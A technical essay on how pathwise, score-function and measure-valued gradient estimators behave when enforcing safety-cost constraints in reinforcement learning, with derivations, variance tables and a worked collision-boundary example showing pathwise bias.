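# How the choice of gradient estimator affects the reliability of safety constraint estimates

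## Safety limits and the gradients used to enforce them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on some measure of harm, such as the time a robot spends in a forbidden zone or the share of its journeys that end in a collision. To keep within the limit, the training algorithm needs the gradient, which is how much each small adjustment to the system would raise or lower the expected harm. The gradient can rarely be calculated exactly, so the algorithm uses a gradient estimator, a procedure that estimates it from random simulations. Estimators differ in how much their results vary from one set of simulations to another. When the measure of harm jumps, as it does at a collision, one popular estimator can give wrong results that vary so little that the error is hard to notice.

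### The constrained problem

The system under training is a policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observed state into an action or into probabilities over actions. The symbol θ stands for its adjustable parameters. A simulated run (the literature also has "episode", "trajectory" and "rollout") starts from a random initial state and alternates actions and new states for a fixed number of steps, the horizon. Chance enters through the starting state, the policy's own choices and disturbances in the physics, so two runs of one policy differ. Each run yields a total reward and a safety cost, a number that measures harm or rule-breaking in that run. Write J_R(θ) for the expected reward, the average over all the runs that the policy could produce, and J_C(θ) for the expected safety cost, or constraint value. The problem is then to

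maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ b,

where b is the stated limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process: the usual mathematical model of states, actions and rewards, with a cost and a limit added.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) extended this framework to large neural networks in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their J_C sums costs over an infinite future, discounting later ones. Most safety benchmarks instead sum undiscounted costs over a finite run, as Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, and J_C has that meaning here unless a source defines it differently. In a typical example, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a suite of eight simulated robot tasks, counts a policy as safe when its cost per run, averaged over 128 runs, is below 25. Safe RLHF applies the same kind of limit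 to language models, maximising a helpfulness score during training while keeping the expected harm score below a threshold (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026).

### What the safety cost measures

Some safety costs are running totals that grow smoothly with the size of the violation, so a slight change in motion changes the cost only slightly. In one CRAX task, a humanoid must walk under a low ceiling, and its cost rises with its height above the threshold. In another, a walker's cost rises with how deep inside a hazard zone its foot lands.

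Other costs record only whether something happened. The same benchmark assigns a fixed cost for hitting a solid obstacle, exceeding a speed limit, touching the ground with a restricted limb or leaving the permitted area. Achiam and colleagues likewise assigned a cost of 1 for being in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Two runs that differ by a centimetre can then receive costs of 0 and 1, and the cost doesn't show how close a safe run came to being unsafe. Sometimes designers can use a graded cost instead. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, sets the penalty equal to a scorer's probability that an answer gives real help with a harmful request, without first rounding it to a yes or a no.

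A limit can also apply to the whole distribution of runs. The most familiar limit of this sort caps the probability that a run is unsafe at any step. Since a probability is the average of a yes-or-no cost scored once per run, it still fits the form J_C(θ) ≤ b, but it is not interchangeable with a cap on the number of unsafe steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give the link between the two in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*:

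P(some step is unsafe) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

Suppose that a policy has a 5% probability of entering a forbidden zone during a run, and that it spends 40 steps there whenever it does. The expected number of steps in the zone is then 2 per run. Capping that expected number at 0.05 would guarantee that the probability of entering is at most 5%, but it would also rule out many policies that meet the 5% limit.

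Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accept that drawback. They spread the permitted probability evenly over the steps, so a 500-step run with 5% permitted would have an allowance of 0.0001 per step. They did this partly because learning tended to stall with a single yes-or-no cost per run, possibly, they suggest, because that cost is so sparse. For a humanoid robot and a small drone, they used a per-step cost that falls gradually as a safe state moves away from the boundary. This smoothing applies only on the safe side, and the cost still jumps by almost 1 at the boundary.

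Tail-risk limits depart further from the expected cost. Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in every run, and another has a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so a limit on J_C does not distinguish them. For this reason, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost over a chosen worst fraction of runs. Over the worst 1%, the CVaR is 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second. The meaning of α varies between papers. The navigation paper writes the worst 5% as α = 0.95, whereas *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) averages over the worst α per cent.

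### The constraint value and the constraint gradient

Whether a policy is within its limit and how its safety would change are separate questions, and they call for separate estimates.

Averaging the safety costs of N simulated runs gives an estimate of the constraint value, J_C(θ). *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) shows that this estimate is unbiased, since each run's cost has expectation J_C(θ) and the mean therefore does too. The proof doesn't require the cost to be smooth, so it applies to a collision flag as well as a height, and it holds whichever gradient estimator the training algorithm uses. If 5% of runs are unsafe, an average over 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

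The guarantee applies to the plain average, but many practical algorithms use other estimators. Mestres and colleagues estimated both the constraint value and its gradient with a critic, a second network that learns to predict future cost. A critic reduces noise but introduces its own errors.

The constraint gradient, ∇J_C(θ), is the list of rates at which J_C changes as each parameter changes. It is not obvious how to estimate it from runs at one setting of θ, because changing θ alters which runs occur and how often. The crudest method is to simulate at two nearby settings and divide the difference in average cost by the gap between them. With 1,000 independent runs at each setting, about 5% of them unsafe, and a gap of 0.01, the division multiplies the combined standard error by 100, to about 1. That is too imprecise to detect a slow rise in the probability of an unsafe run, and a network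 with thousands of parameters would need a separate comparison for each. Mohamed and colleagues survey three better methods, and the choice among them affects only the gradient estimate. Pathwise estimators differentiate each simulated run, score-function estimators weight each run's cost by the derivative of a log-probability, and measure-valued estimators compare costs under two related distributions.

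### Where the gradient enters training

A common way to enforce the limit is to fold it into the objective with an adjustable weight λ, the multiplier:

L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ (J_C(θ) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

This combined objective is the Lagrangian. Training alternates between two moves, with step sizes η and κ:

θ ← θ + η (∇J_R(θ) − λ ∇J_C(θ))

λ ← max(0, λ + κ (J_C(θ) − b)).

While the policy's cost exceeds the limit b, the multiplier rises and gives safety more weight in the next policy step. Once the cost drops below b, the multiplier falls. A fixed weight would be simpler, but Achiam and colleagues found it hard to choose one. When they rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a circle, a weight of 1 produced policies with very high safety costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward.

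Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the adjustable weight, or multiplier, accumulates past violations as an integral controller does, so training can overshoot the limit and oscillate around it. Guin and Bhatnagar (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove convergence for a version in which the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, and the policy more slowly than the critics. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *GUARD*, a benchmark of safe-learning algorithms, that when the method is used with deep networks, as it usually is, no theorem guarantees that the policy will satisfy the limit.

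The multiplier update needs only an estimate of the constraint's value, but the policy update needs an estimate of its gradient. The multiplier can therefore correctly keep rising in response to a breach while the gradient estimate it scales points in a useless direction.

The gradient's other job is prediction. Before an algorithm changes the parameters by a small step δ, it can forecast the new policy's expected cost:

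J_C(θ + δ) ≈ J_C(θ) + δ · ∇J_C(θ).

It then picks the step with the highest predicted reward among those whose forecast is at or below b. The algorithm by Achiam and colleagues combines this linear forecast with a trust region, which caps how far the policy may move in one update. Suppose the current value is 0.04, the limit is 0.05 and the true slope along the proposed direction is 0.2. A step of length 0.05 would bring the value to the limit. If the slope were estimated at 0.1, the algorithm would allow a step twice as long, and the new policy's value would be about 0.06, above the limit.

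Dai and colleagues bound the error of the forecast by ½ε‖δ‖², where ε is the largest curvature of J_C along the step, so halving the step cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound assumes that J_C is twice differentiable and that the gradient is exact, so it covers the error from ignoring curvature but not any error in the gradient. Gradient error matters because their algorithm uses the gradient's length to decide whether to apply the limit in an update. Under the linear forecast, the distance from the current parameters to the edge of the permitted set is |J_C(θ) − b| / ‖∇J_C(θ)‖. If the policy is currently safe and this distance exceeds the radius of the trust region, the algorithm drops the constraint for that update and takes a full step towards higher reward. An estimated gradient that is wrongly close to zero greatly overstates the distance, which can lead the algorithm to drop the constraint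 when the edge is within the trust region.

Forecasts can also be wrong because they estimate a slightly different quantity from the one needed. The forecasting method in Achiam and colleagues' algorithm assumes discounted costs over an infinite horizon. Dai and colleagues applied it to a finite, undiscounted sum of costs in a simple environment where the cost depended only on position along a line. The error in the predicted change was sometimes larger than the change itself.

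### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Let g be the true value of one component of the constraint gradient and ĝ an estimate of it from a batch of runs. A new batch would give a different ĝ. The bias is E[ĝ] − g, the gap between the estimator's average over endless repetitions and the truth. The variance is E[(ĝ − E[ĝ])²], the scatter of the estimates around their own average. To combine them, split the error into (ĝ − E[ĝ]) + (E[ĝ] − g) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

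E[(ĝ − g)²] = bias² + variance.

The left-hand side is the mean squared error.

When ĝ is an average over N independent runs, its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, but its bias doesn't change. For example, an unbiased estimator with a single-run variance of 4 has a mean squared error of 0.04 after 100 runs, while an estimator with a single-run variance of 0.04 and a bias of 0.1 has a mean squared error of about 0.01. After 1,000 runs, the errors are 0.004 and still about 0.01. The unbiased estimator has the lower error above around 400 runs.

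Variance is also easier to detect than bias. The spread of the individual runs usually gives a fair idea of it, although a batch can miss rare, very unsafe runs. A thousand estimates that agree closely may still all be biased by the same amount, and the only way to detect this is to compare them with the true gradient or with an estimator known to be unbiased. Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimators because standard theorems then guarantee that optimisation converges. Mestres and colleagues extend the theory to biased estimators. They show that, under conditions on step sizes and smoothness, a policy that starts out safe will with high probability exceed its limit during training by no more than an amount that depends on the estimators' bias and a sampling error. Using more runs shrinks the sampling error towards zero but does not remove the bias. They had no tight figures for the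 biases of the estimators they used for their two robots.

### A running example

The smallest problem that contains the difficulty has one parameter and one random number. A robot moves along a line towards a boundary at 0. It aims for the point θ and, because of a random disturbance w, stops at

x = θ + w,

where w follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The run is unsafe, with a safety cost of 1, when x ≥ 0; otherwise the cost is 0. The constraint value is therefore the probability that w is at least −θ. Set θ = −1.645, so that the robot aims 1.645 units short of the boundary. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 0.05, so 5% of runs are unsafe.

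Let the limit b also be 5%, and suppose that the robot earns more reward the closer it aims to the boundary. The probability of ending on the wrong side is easy to check by simulation, since about 50 of 1,000 runs will do so. The constrained algorithm also needs the slope, which is how fast that probability rises with θ. We can calculate the slope exactly from the normal distribution and compare each of the three estimators with it.

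## How the three estimators are derived and when each is unbiased

In the running example, the probability of ending on the wrong side of the boundary is the area under the standard normal curve above −θ. Its slope with respect to θ is therefore the height of that curve at 1.645, about 0.103, but most policies have no such formula.

Let x stand for whatever chance produces in a run: the stopping point here, or every state and action in a longer run. Write p(x;θ) for its probability density and f(x) for its safety cost. For a single parameter θ, the constraint gradient is

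∇θ E[f(x)] = ∇θ ∫ p(x;θ) f(x) dx.

Moving the derivative onto p gives ∫ f(x) ∇θp(x;θ) dx, but we can't sample from ∇θp because it is not a density: it is negative in some places and integrates to zero. Each of the three estimators rewrites the integral in terms of expectations, which can be estimated by averaging samples. Each derivation also swaps a derivative with an integral, and the estimator is unbiased when that swap is valid.

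### The pathwise estimator

The pathwise method moves θ out of the distribution and into the cost. Write x = g(ε,θ), where ε is random but its distribution does not involve θ. For a Gaussian with mean θ and standard deviation σ, this is x = θ + σε, with ε standard normal. Then

∇θ E[f(x)] = ∇θ E[f(g(ε,θ))]

= E[∇θ f(g(ε,θ))]

= E[f′(x) · ∂g/∂θ].

The first line replaces an average over x with an average over ε, the second moves the derivative inside that average, and the third applies the chain rule. When θ is the mean of a Gaussian, ∂g/∂θ = 1, so the estimate is the average slope of the cost at the sampled points.

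In a longer run, g includes the physics. If the simulator computes each new state as s′ = F(s, a, w), from the state s, the action a and a disturbance w, then a change in θ alters the new state in two ways:

ds′/dθ = ∂F/∂s · ds/dθ + ∂F/∂a · da/dθ.

A differentiable simulator computes the two derivatives of F, and software applies the rule from the first step to the last. This gives the derivative of the final cost for that run, with all its random numbers held fixed.

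Some distributions have no convenient g. Samplers for the gamma distribution, for instance, propose values and reject some of them, and the decision to reject is not differentiable. Mohamed and colleagues describe a way round this, which is to hold the sample's quantile fixed. If G(x;θ) is the probability of a value below x, differentiating G(x;θ) = constant gives

dx/dθ = −(∂G/∂θ) / p(x;θ).

Any sampler can then generate x. For the Gaussian mean the formula gives 1, as before.

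The swap in the second line is the delicate step. A derivative is the limit of the quotient [f(g(ε,θ+h)) − f(g(ε,θ))]/h as h shrinks to zero. The dominated convergence theorem allows the limit to pass inside the average if a single random quantity M, with a finite mean, bounds the size of the quotient for every small h. *Stochastic derivative estimation for max-stable random fields* (2018) gives the usual sufficient condition. With probability 1, the cost must be differentiable at the current θ, and it must also be Lipschitz near it, meaning that

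|f(g(ε,θ₁)) − f(g(ε,θ₂))| ≤ M |θ₁ − θ₂|.

M may differ from run to run, provided that its mean is finite. *Unbiased estimates for gradients of stochastic network performance measures* (2012) proves a theorem of this kind and gives conditions under which arithmetic operations, maxima and minima preserve the required properties. This is useful because many safety costs have the form max(0, x), where x is the distance past a threshold. This cost has a kink at x = 0, but a Gaussian x equals 0 with probability zero. Elsewhere the slope is 0 or 1, and its average is the probability that x is positive, which equals the derivative of E[max(0, x)] with respect to θ.

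A jump breaks the condition because a run that crosses it changes the quotient by 1/h, however small h is. This is why pathwise estimates fail on collision flags. *Differential ML with a Difference* (2025), a paper on pricing financial options, gives the rule of thumb that the swap typically holds when the payoff is continuous in the parameter and fails otherwise. Exceptions are rare, but they mean that continuity is not enough without the bound M. For example, the Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 at almost every point, so a pathwise estimator applied to it would return 0 in every run.

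### The score-function estimator

The score-function method leaves the cost alone and differentiates the density:

∇θ E[f(x)] = ∫ f(x) ∇θp(x;θ) dx

= ∫ p(x;θ) f(x) [∇θp(x;θ) / p(x;θ)] dx

= E[f(x) ∇θ log p(x;θ)].

The second line multiplies and divides by p, which turns the integral back into an average over samples from p. The third uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log p = ∇p/p. Statisticians call ∇θ log p the score. For a Gaussian with mean θ, the score is (x − θ)/σ², which is positive when x is above θ and negative when x is below it. If higher-cost samples tend to lie above θ, the products of cost and score average to a positive number, so raising θ raises the expected cost.

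Nothing in the derivation differentiates f, so the cost may jump. For a whole run, the density is a product of the probability of the starting state, the probabilities of the actions and the probabilities of the physical transitions. Its logarithm is a sum, and when only the action probabilities involve θ, the rest drop out on differentiation:

∇θ log p(run) = Σ ∇θ log π(action | state; θ),

where π is the policy and the sum covers every step. The algorithm therefore needs no model of the physics and can learn from a simulator without derivatives or from a real robot. It does need the probability density of whatever random choices depend on θ. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state has no such density to differentiate, and the algorithm must add noise to its actions or know the density of the disturbances. The sum also gains a term with every step, which tends to raise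 the variance in long runs.

A baseline is a constant β subtracted from the cost to reduce that variance. It leaves the mean unchanged because the score averages to zero:

E[∇θ log p] = ∫ ∇θp dx = ∇θ ∫ p dx = ∇θ 1 = 0.

Hence E[(f(x) − β) ∇θ log p] is the same for every β. The variance does depend on β. Writing s for the score, it equals E[(f − β)²s²] minus the squared gradient, and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives

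β* = E[f s²] / E[s²].

The optimal baseline β is an average of the cost that gives more weight to samples with large scores. Most implementations use a running average of past costs instead. Mohamed and colleagues recommend this as the simplest option, though they note that it is not optimal and does not guarantee lower variance than using no baseline. The baseline must also be independent of the sample it adjusts, because a β computed from the same batch is correlated with that batch's scores and can introduce a small bias.

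The survey by Mohamed and colleagues lists three conditions for swapping the gradient and the integral in the first line. The density must be continuously differentiable in θ, the product f·p must be integrable and differentiable, and one integrable function must bound the size of f∇θp at every θ under consideration. A bounded cost with Gaussian noise of fixed variance satisfies all three, even if the cost is discontinuous.

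The set of possible outcomes must also stay the same as θ changes. The survey's counterexample is a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to θ, with cost f(x) = x. The expected cost is θ/2, so the true gradient is 1/2. Inside the interval the density is 1/θ and the score is −1/θ, so the estimator's mean is −(θ/2)/θ = −1/2, which has the wrong sign. Raising θ lowers the density inside the interval and also extends the interval to higher costs. The score accounts for the lower density but omits the effect of moving the endpoint, which is the cost there times the density there, θ · 1/θ = 1. The estimator would be biased in the same way for a policy that chose its speed uniformly between zero and a learned maximum.

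When both methods are valid, integration by parts converts one into the other. Raising the mean of a Gaussian slides its density along the axis, so ∂p/∂θ = −∂p/∂x, and

∫ f (∂p/∂θ) dx = −∫ f (∂p/∂x) dx = ∫ f′ p dx.

The left side is the mean of the score-function estimator and the right side is the mean of the pathwise estimator. The last step assumes that f has no jumps and does not grow too fast. Parmas and Sugiyama (2021), in *A unified view of likelihood ratio and reparameterization gradients*, extend this equality to many dimensions using the divergence theorem. They interpret the two estimators as ways of tracking probability as it moves. The pathwise estimator follows each portion of probability to its new position, while the score-function estimator measures how much the density rises or falls at each fixed position.

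### The measure-valued estimator

The measure-valued method also differentiates the density, but it then splits the derivative by sign. Since ∇θp integrates to zero, its positive part and its negative part enclose equal areas. Call that area c. Dividing each part by c produces two genuine densities, p⁺ and p⁻, so that

∇θp(x;θ) = c (p⁺(x) − p⁻(x)),

∇θ E[f(x)] = c (E⁺[f(x)] − E⁻[f(x)]),

where E⁺ and E⁻ are averages under the two new densities. The estimator draws a sample from each, evaluates the cost at both and multiplies the difference by c.

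For a Gaussian mean, the density and its derivative are

p(x;θ) = (1/(σ√(2π))) exp(−(x − θ)²/(2σ²)),

∂p/∂θ = ((x − θ)/σ²) p(x;θ).

The derivative is positive for x > θ. To find the area on that side, substitute x = θ + σr:

c = ∫ ((x − θ)/σ²) p(x;θ) dx, over x > θ

= (1/(σ√(2π))) ∫ r exp(−r²/2) dr, over r > 0

= 1/(σ√(2π)).

The integral in r equals 1, so r exp(−r²/2) is itself a density, that of the Rayleigh distribution. It describes the distance from the origin of a point whose two coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The positive part is therefore the distribution of θ + σR, with R Rayleigh-distributed, and by symmetry the negative part is that of θ − σR. The result is

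∇θ E[f(x)] = (1/(σ√(2π))) (E[f(θ + σR)] − E[f(θ − σR)]).

Bhatt, Koppel and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Policy Gradient using Weak Derivatives for Reinforcement Learning*, use the name Rayleigh. Mohamed and colleagues and *Malliavin Calculus with Weak Derivatives for Counterfactual Stochastic Optimization* (2025) write the same thing as a difference of two Weibull distributions, since the Rayleigh is a Weibull with shape parameter 2. Sampling from the Rayleigh takes one line of code, R = √(−2 ln U), with U uniform between 0 and 1.

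The formula resembles a finite difference, a crude method that compares costs at two nearby settings. The mean of R is √(π/2), so the average distance between the two points is 2σ√(π/2) = σ√(2π), which is the divisor. This is about 2.5σ, so the estimator never divides by a tiny gap, and unlike a finite difference, its mean is the exact derivative.

The formula holds for every bounded, continuous cost by the definition of a weak derivative. Mohamed and colleagues cite extensions to unbounded costs and to costs with jumps, as long as the jumps fall where p⁺ and p⁻ both place zero probability. A collision boundary at a single point satisfies this condition under Gaussian noise. The formula also works for the uniform distribution on which the score-function method fails. The positive part puts all its probability on the edge θ, the negative part is the original uniform distribution, and c = 1/θ,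 so for f(x) = x the estimate averages (1/θ)(θ − θ/2) = 1/2. However, a cost that jumped exactly at θ would violate the condition, because the positive part puts all its probability there.

The split is not unique, because adding the same density to both parts and rescaling gives another valid one. The version with no overlap is the Hahn–Jordan decomposition, which *Efficient Counterfactual Estimation of Conditional Greeks via Malliavin-based Weak Derivatives* (2026) applies to the sensitivities of financial prices. This decomposition tends to give low variance, but some standard splits overlap. For example, for the derivative with respect to a Gaussian's standard deviation, the usual negative part is the Gaussian itself, and the positive part is a two-humped distribution called the double-sided Maxwell.

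To apply the method to a policy, Bhatt and colleagues branch the simulation. From one state, they draw one action from the positive part and another from the negative part, then follow the ordinary policy in both branches and multiply the difference in total reward by the constant. Because their rewards run over an infinite, discounted future, they also draw the length of the branches at random in a way that keeps the estimate unbiased. For a run of T steps, the product rule turns the derivative into a sum of T such comparisons, one per step. An algorithm can branch at every step, or it can branch at one randomly chosen step and multiply the result by T, which keeps the mean correct but adds variance.

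### Origins in stochastic simulation

All three methods were used to study queues, inventories and other systems that engineers could simulate but not solve before they were used to train neural networks. A typical question was how much the average wait in a queue would change if each service took slightly longer. In *Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, a review of the field, Fu (2005) states the assumption behind most of this work, that each simulation takes a lot of computation, so an analyst should extract as much information as possible from it.

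The score-function method is the oldest of the three. According to the survey, Miller derived it in 1967 for nuclear reactor design and Rubinstein in 1969 for optimisation by random sampling. In the 1980s, Glynn and, separately, Reiman and Weiss developed it for queues as the likelihood ratio method. Williams brought it to reinforcement learning in 1992 as REINFORCE. Ho and Cao introduced the pathwise method in 1983 as infinitesimal perturbation analysis, which traces how a tiny delay to one customer spreads through a network of queues. In 1987, Gong and Ho adapted it to some discontinuous problems by averaging over part of the randomness before differentiating. Machine learning researchers widely adopted the pathwise method from 2014 as the reparameterisation trick. Pflug introduced weak derivatives, the basis of the measure-valued method, in 1989.

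Which method an estimator belongs to depends partly on how the analyst describes the randomness. *A Unified View of the IPA, SF, and LR Gradient Estimation Techniques* showed that perturbation analysis is a degenerate special case of the likelihood ratio method if the random outcome is defined suitably. Other definitions give a mixture of the two. If x = g(ε,θ) and the distribution of ε also depends on θ, the gradient is the sum of a pathwise term and a score-function term. An analyst can therefore use pathwise derivatives for the smooth parts of a simulation and scores for the rest.

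### Requirements and price

The derivations impose different demands on the simulator and the policy.

| | Pathwise | Score-function | Measure-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives needed | Cost, physics and sampling path | Log-probability of the random choices | Decomposition of the density's derivative |
| Black-box cost or simulator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discrete actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations per sample | One, plus its derivative | One | Two for each parameter |
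| Main condition for no bias | Continuous cost along the path, with an integrable bound | Differentiable density, fixed set of outcomes | Bounded or integrable cost, with no jump where the two parts concentrate probability |

Discrete actions show how the estimators differ. Suppose a policy overtakes with probability θ and waits otherwise, with expected safety costs f(1) and f(0). The expected cost is θf(1) + (1 − θ)f(0), and its derivative is f(1) − f(0). The measure-valued method simulates both choices and subtracts the cost of waiting from the cost of overtaking. The score-function method simulates one choice, and returns f(1)/θ if the policy overtook and −f(0)/(1 − θ) if it waited. This estimate is unbiased, but it can be large when θ is close to 0 or 1. For the pathwise method, the natural sampling rule is to overtake when a uniform random number is below θ. With that number held fixed,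 a tiny change in θ almost never alters the choice, so the pathwise estimate is 0. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (2022) corrects this by adding a term that compares the sampled outcome with an alternative that a small change in θ could have produced. Its definition covers costs with a bounded derivative, so it handles jumps in the random choice but not in the cost itself.

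The measure-valued method is general, but it needs many more simulations than the other two methods. For N samples and D parameters, Mohamed and colleagues put the computation on the order of N(D + L) for the other two and 2NDL for the measure-valued method, where L is the computation needed to evaluate the cost function once. With 100 samples and 1,000 parameters, the other two each need 100 simulations, while the measure-valued method needs 200,000. For the pathwise method, L includes computing the simulator's derivative.

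The gap is smaller for a neural-network policy, because θ can be the network's outputs instead of its weights. The network usually outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each component of the action, and the chain rule converts derivatives with respect to those outputs into derivatives for all the weights. *An Analysis of Measure-Valued Derivatives for Policy Gradients* (Carvalho and Peters, 2022) counts only the outputs. For a robot with six motors, such a network has twelve outputs, so the measure-valued estimator needs 24 evaluations at each sampled state, however large the network is.

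Each of those evaluations must start from the same state, which a physical robot cannot easily return to. Carvalho and Peters therefore use a critic's predictions of future reward instead of new runs, and any errors in those predictions carry over to the estimate. In their software, this took about as much computing time as the pathwise method, which evaluates the critic fewer times but has to differentiate through it.

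Finite differences can still be used when an algorithm can only run the simulator, but they are biased, and Fu notes that with a small enough gap the noise can even give the estimate the wrong sign. They also make optimisation slower. According to Fu, the error in the parameters typically shrinks as n^(−1/3) after n steps with finite differences and as n^(−1/2) with unbiased gradients. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as many steps with finite differences, compared with 100 times as many with unbiased gradients.

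### A worked example with a quadratic cost

If the cost is f(x) = x² and x is Gaussian with mean θ and standard deviation σ, the expected cost is θ² + σ², so the true gradient is 2θ. The cost is smooth and the Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so all three estimators are unbiased.

The pathwise estimate from one sample is 2x = 2θ + 2σε. Its mean is 2θ, and its variance is 4σ² for every θ.

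The score-function estimate is x²(x − θ)/σ². Substituting x = θ + σε turns it into

(θ²/σ)ε + 2θε² + σε³.

The odd powers of ε average to zero and ε² averages to 1, so the mean is again 2θ. Using E[ε⁴] = 3 and E[ε⁶] = 15, the variance is

θ⁴/σ² + 14θ² + 15σ².

The first term grows quickly with θ because the estimator multiplies the whole cost by a random score, even though most of that cost is the constant θ². Subtracting the mean cost, θ² + σ², as a baseline lowers the variance to 8θ² + 10σ². The best constant baseline, from the formula for β*, is θ² + 3σ², which lowers the variance to 8θ² + 6σ².

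The measure-valued estimate is [(θ + σR)² − (θ − σR′)²]/(σ√(2π)). Coupling the two evaluations means using the same Rayleigh number for both, so that R′ = R. The estimate then simplifies to 4θR/√(2π). Since R has mean √(π/2), the estimate has mean 2θ, and its variance is (16/π − 4)θ², or about 1.09θ². With independent numbers, the mean is the same and the variance is (8/π − 2)θ² + (4/π)σ², or about 0.55θ² + 1.27σ².

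For σ = 1, the variances of a single estimate are as follows.

| Estimator | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Score-function, no baseline | 15 | 30 | 222 |
| Score-function, mean-cost baseline | 10 | 18 | 82 |
| Score-function, best constant baseline | 6 | 14 | 78 |
| Measure-valued, independent | 1.27 | 1.82 | 6.19 |
| Measure-valued, coupled | 0 | 1.09 | 9.84 |

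Coupling reduces variance when θ is within about 1.5 standard deviations of zero and increases it beyond that. At θ = 3, moving away from the mean raises the cost on one side and mostly lowers it on the other, so a large R raises one evaluation and tends to lower the other, and subtracting them adds their fluctuations. Each measure-valued estimate uses two evaluations, and using two for the pathwise method would halve its variance to 2, which is still above the coupled estimate's variance at θ = 1.

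Mohamed and colleagues recommend testing software on problems with known gradients, starting with about 10,000 samples. They also advise checking that different unbiased estimators agree on a variety of costs. This variety matters for safety because a pathwise implementation can pass the x² test and still fail on a discontinuous cost.

### Why no estimator always has the lowest variance

The pathwise method has lower variance than the score-function method at every θ in the table, and theory partly explains why. *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014) states that, for a quadratic cost and a Gaussian mean, the score-function variance without a baseline is at least 2.5 times the pathwise variance. The formulas above give a minimum ratio of 15/4, or 3.75. *Variance reduction properties of the reparameterization trick* (2018) shows that pathwise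 variances are no larger than score-function variances under simplifying assumptions.

*Variance Comparison between Infinitesimal Perturbation Analysis and Likelihood Ratio Estimators* (Cui, Liu and Wang, 2022) proves a more general result. Let Y(θ) be the cost of a run with its random numbers held fixed. If Y·Y″ is never negative and the logarithm of the density is concave in θ, the score-function variance is at least twice the pathwise variance. The quadratic satisfies both conditions; it meets the first because Y = (θ + σε)² is never negative and Y″ = 2. The theorem applies to the score-function estimator without a baseline, and it does not cover costs for which Y·Y″ can be negative. For such costs, *On the Variance of Single-Run Unbiased Stochastic Derivative Estimators* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2020) had already given examples in which the pathwise variance is larger.

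The cost f(x) = cos(kx), with θ = 0 and σ = 1, shows the reversal. The pathwise estimate is −k sin(kx), which grows with the slope of the cost. At k = 0.1 the cost is nearly flat over the likely range of x, and the pathwise variance is about 0.0001, compared with almost 1 for the score-function estimate. At k = 5 the samples spread over several ripples, so the slopes mostly cancel in the average, but the pathwise variance is about 12.5. The score-function estimate is cos(kx)·x, which is never larger in magnitude than x, and its variance is about 0.5. The measure-valued estimate with independent samples has a variance of about 0.16. Mohamed and colleagues found similar changes of order when they plotted the variances for several families of costs, and concluded that no ranking holds universally.

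The score-function method can also have the lowest variance of the three. Suppose, again with σ = 1, that the cost is 1 in a narrow band from the mean to 0.2 above it and 0 elsewhere, with straight ramps 0.01 wide at the two edges so that the cost is continuous and the pathwise estimate is unbiased. The ramps have slopes of ±100, and about one sample in 125 lands on one of them, so the pathwise variance is about 80. The measure-valued variance is about 0.003, and the score-function variance is about 0.001. The score, x − θ, is close to zero throughout the band, so the score-function estimator gives each sample there a very small weight, whereas the measure-valued estimator multiplies every cost difference by the same constant, 0.4.

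## Yes-or-no safety costs and discontinuous dynamics

As the ramps in the last example narrow, the pathwise estimator stays unbiased, but its variance grows without limit. Once the ramps vanish and the cost jumps, as a collision flag does, every sampled slope is 0, so the estimator has zero variance but is biased.

### The missing boundary term

Take a cost that is 0 short of the boundary and h(x) beyond it, with x = θ + w as in the running example. The constraint value is

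J(θ) = ∫ h(θ + w) p(w) dw, over w > −θ,

where p is the density of the disturbance. The parameter appears both inside the integral and in its lower limit, so Leibniz's rule for differentiating an integral gives two terms:

dJ/dθ = ∫ h′(θ + w) p(w) dw + h(0) p(−θ).

The first is the interior term, which averages the slope of the cost over the runs that are already unsafe. The second is the boundary term, which accounts for runs that become unsafe. When θ rises by a small amount dθ, a fraction p(−θ)dθ of the runs crosses the boundary, and the cost of each jumps by h(0).

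The pathwise estimator averages the slopes of individual runs, so its mean equals the interior term alone. With w held fixed, almost every run lies strictly on one side of the boundary and stays there under a small enough change in θ. Automatic differentiation also omits the boundary's effect when a program contains an if-statement, because it differentiates the branch that the run took but not the condition that selected it.

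For a collision flag, h is 1 everywhere beyond the boundary, so the interior term is 0 and the pathwise estimate misses the whole gradient. A partial loss can be harder to spot. Suppose the safety cost inside the zone is 1 plus the depth of the intrusion, so that h(x) = 1 + x. At θ = −1.645, the interior term is 0.05 and the boundary term is 0.103, so the true gradient is 0.153. The pathwise estimate averages 0.05. Its sign is right and its variance looks ordinary, but it is only a third of the correct size.

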